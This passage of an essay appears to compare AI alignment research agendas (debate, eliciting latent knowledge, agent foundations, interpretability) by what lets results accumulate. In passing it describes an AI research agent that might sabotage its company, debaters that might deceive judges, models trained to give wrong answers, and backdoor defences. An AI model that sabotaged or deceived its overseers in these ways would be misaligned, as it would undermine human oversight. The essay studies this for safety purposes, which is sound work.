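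In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. With debate, human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker language models acting as judges answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 48 percent. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, as Irving and colleagues had hoped, although more persuasive debaters could instead have become better at deceiving them.

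Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate more widely, with language models as judges and tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic as well as QuALITY. Debate did better than consultancy on every kind of task. It also did better than the judge answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. This considerably limits what the earlier findings show about supervising future systems, which may be hard to supervise because they reason better than the judge. Giving debaters a text that the judge can't see doesn't imitate that advantage very well.

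So these papers also formed a chain, with a common dataset, a common comparison and three groups of researchers. The groups overlapped, because Samuel Bowman co-wrote both the New York papers and Khan's. The researchers also had a number to improve, judge accuracy, but they could measure it only on questions with known answers.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) combines the theory and the experiments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debate; being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest; it stays honest while in use; and the setting can tolerate occasional mistakes. The experiments with QuALITY don't establish the second part for a system much more capable than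 its judge. The sketch lists what researchers would still have to solve, so later work can take up specific problems.

Human judges remain a weak point. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debaters' instructions fix the evidence and the conclusion of each turn and vary only the style of reasoning that connects them. If the style alone changes a verdict, the better-supported side may not win. The 2018 proposal had already treated human judgement as something to test, so this challenges an old and important assumption.

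### Research that people can only argue about

At first, people could mostly only reason about debate, but it became easier to test once language models could argue. Joe Carlsmith uses this kind of difference to classify alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because he wants to know which research AI systems could safely take over, and therefore which research people can evaluate. Some research aims to improve a number. In what he calls "normal science", a broader use of the term than Kuhn's, people judge hypotheses by experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can't do either when they need an answer, so they have to rely on thinking and argument.

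People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. Philosophers still disagree about problems that are centuries old, while biologists and physicists agree on a great deal. Carlsmith accepts that experimental work also needs hard thinking. Einstein's theory of relativity required an enormous conceptual advance, but others could check its mathematics and predictions. Rao and colleagues needed some conceptual thought to suspect that answer length was confounding their experiment, but they could then test this by matching the lengths.

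Research on eliciting latent knowledge began as conceptual work. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might know this, but it would be hard to train it to say so because the people who grade its answers see only the camera image. The researchers would propose a training method and then look for a scenario in which it would fail. In early 2022 they invited proposals from anyone, received 197 and awarded 32 prizes. The agenda therefore had specific defects to fix, a stable research group, a way for newcomers to contribute and some money. But it had no test for whether a counterexample was realistic or a repair was good enough, and entrants mostly depended on the centre's judgement.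 Researchers built on each other's work more once they began running experiments. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction representing truth in language models without using labels, others showed that their method could pick up unrelated features, and Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts so that there would be a known truth to recover. The centre turned to mathematics, including a 2024 paper on defending models against hidden backdoors.

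Agent foundations studies what it means for an ideal agent to reason and choose well, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among people close to it. Theorems accumulated here. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, and showed that two such programs can cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Their result assumed unlimited computing power, and Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limits. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, such that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them. Anyone with the training can check these proofs. But a proof only shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, and researchers can't easily test whether the definitions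 describe the AI systems people build. Carlsmith counts this work as conceptual for that kind of reason, even though mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check. The agenda also had few experiments for a newcomer to try, and it lost some of its appeal when language models became very capable without anyone having a theory of agency.

### Comparing the conditions

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a specialist in any of these agendas might change several of them.

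| Condition | Sparse dictionaries and circuits | Emergent misalignment | Debate | Eliciting latent knowledge | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something anyone can study | Yes | Yes | Partly | Later | Mathematics only |
| Cheap, quick experiments | Yes | Yes | Only with model judges | Later | No |
| Definite defects to repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the theorems |
| Shared measure | From 2024, flawed | From the start, flawed | Judge accuracy, or a proof | Not at first | Proof, but no test of relevance |
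| Reusable code, data or models | Yes | Yes | Some | Later | Theorems |
| A group that publishes steadily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routes for newcomers | Many | Many | Some | Prizes | Few |
| Money and prestige | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Accumulation so far** | Strong | Strong on results, weak on explanations | Moderate | Weak, then better | In the mathematics |

Every agenda had a group that published steadily and some defects to repair, so these can't explain why some agendas built on their own results more than others, though an agenda without them might not get far. Money and newcomers don't seem to be enough, since the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge attracted plenty of proposals but didn't lead to a long series of results that built on one another. Accumulation is most closely associated with having a way for strangers to check a result without relying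 on its author's judgement, such as an experiment on an open model or a proof. This explains why debate theory could advance with almost none of the equipment that interpretability had. It also fits the history of emergent misalignment, where people agreed on how to check whether a model misbehaves but not on how to check why.

This condition differs somewhat from having a shared score. SAE research built on itself before 2024 without an agreed score, because other researchers could train a dictionary, change a feature and see what the model did.

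### What researchers and funders could supply

Meeting some of these conditions mostly takes money and effort. Funders could pay for software, datasets and trained models, support a group for long enough to publish a series of papers, and train newcomers. They could also pay people to repeat important experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated over a million answers to find out how general one result was, and few researchers hoping to discover something new would do that. Outside funders have less influence over whether companies release the weights of their models.

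Other conditions depend on the subject. Funding can't make human judges as fast as a computer program, or supply a correct answer to check against when nobody can answer the question. If a danger appears only in systems much more capable than today's, researchers can't yet observe it directly.

But these limits aren't completely fixed. Carlsmith notes that as models improved, researchers became able to test ideas about deception and supervision that had been purely theoretical. Researchers can also construct test cases where they know the answer. "Toy Models of Superposition" did this with invented features, the debate experiments with hidden stories, and Mallen and colleagues with models trained to make particular mistakes. Each constructed problem let others join in, though people then had to ask how much it resembled the real one. Funders who want an agenda to build on its own results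 should probably pay for more of these test cases before they pay for more researchers, unlike the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge, which brought in the people first.

### The risk of choosing what is easy to measure

All this could draw people towards problems that are easy to measure and away from the ones that matter, and there is good evidence for this worry. SAE researchers spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing whether it helped anyone, and researchers on emergent misalignment kept finding new ways to raise a score based on eight questions. Both subjects attracted people partly because a student could get a result quickly. A field that rewards steady output will tend to undervalue someone who spends three years trying to define the problem.

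How much harm a drift towards measurable problems would do depends on how much conceptual research alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of it. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a nearer goal, AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, mainly requires more of the experimental work people already do. Those systems could then help with the rest. If this is right, the drift would do limited harm for now. Otherwise, the field could accumulate results for years and still lack an essential idea.

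The objection applies more to some conditions than others. Good software and long-term funding don't push people towards a particular measure, and conceptual researchers would benefit from stable jobs as much as anyone. Using a single score to decide who gets published is much more dangerous. Funders could lower the risk by judging separately whether others will be able to build on a proposal and whether the problem is worth solving. They could also set aside some money for important problems where others won't be able to build on the work. The proxy tasks that DeepMind's researchers recommend are another partial safeguard, since they tie the measure to a practical goal.

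### How little five cases can prove

Comparing the five agendas in the table can't show how much each of the eight conditions contributed. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. An agenda with open models usually has cheap experiments, which produce code that others can reuse, which attracts newcomers.

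The cases aren't independent either. Emergent misalignment researchers used SAEs from interpretability, and Christiano worked on both debate and eliciting latent knowledge. The agendas also differ in age, and a young one may look productive because its easy problems are still unsolved. All of them are well known, so the comparison leaves out any agenda that had all eight conditions and disappeared anyway. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which agendas did well, and may find the conditions more easily in those.

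Sudden changes within one agenda would be better evidence, because they could show whether a particular tool changed what researchers did, which the history of a whole agenda can't. For example, Google released full sets of dictionaries for some models and not for others of similar size, and the circuit-tracer library made attribution graphs much easier to build from May 2025. Someone could count how many outside groups studied circuits in each model before and after these releases, and how often they corrected one another. The comparison would be imperfect because people tend to make tools for models that are already popular.
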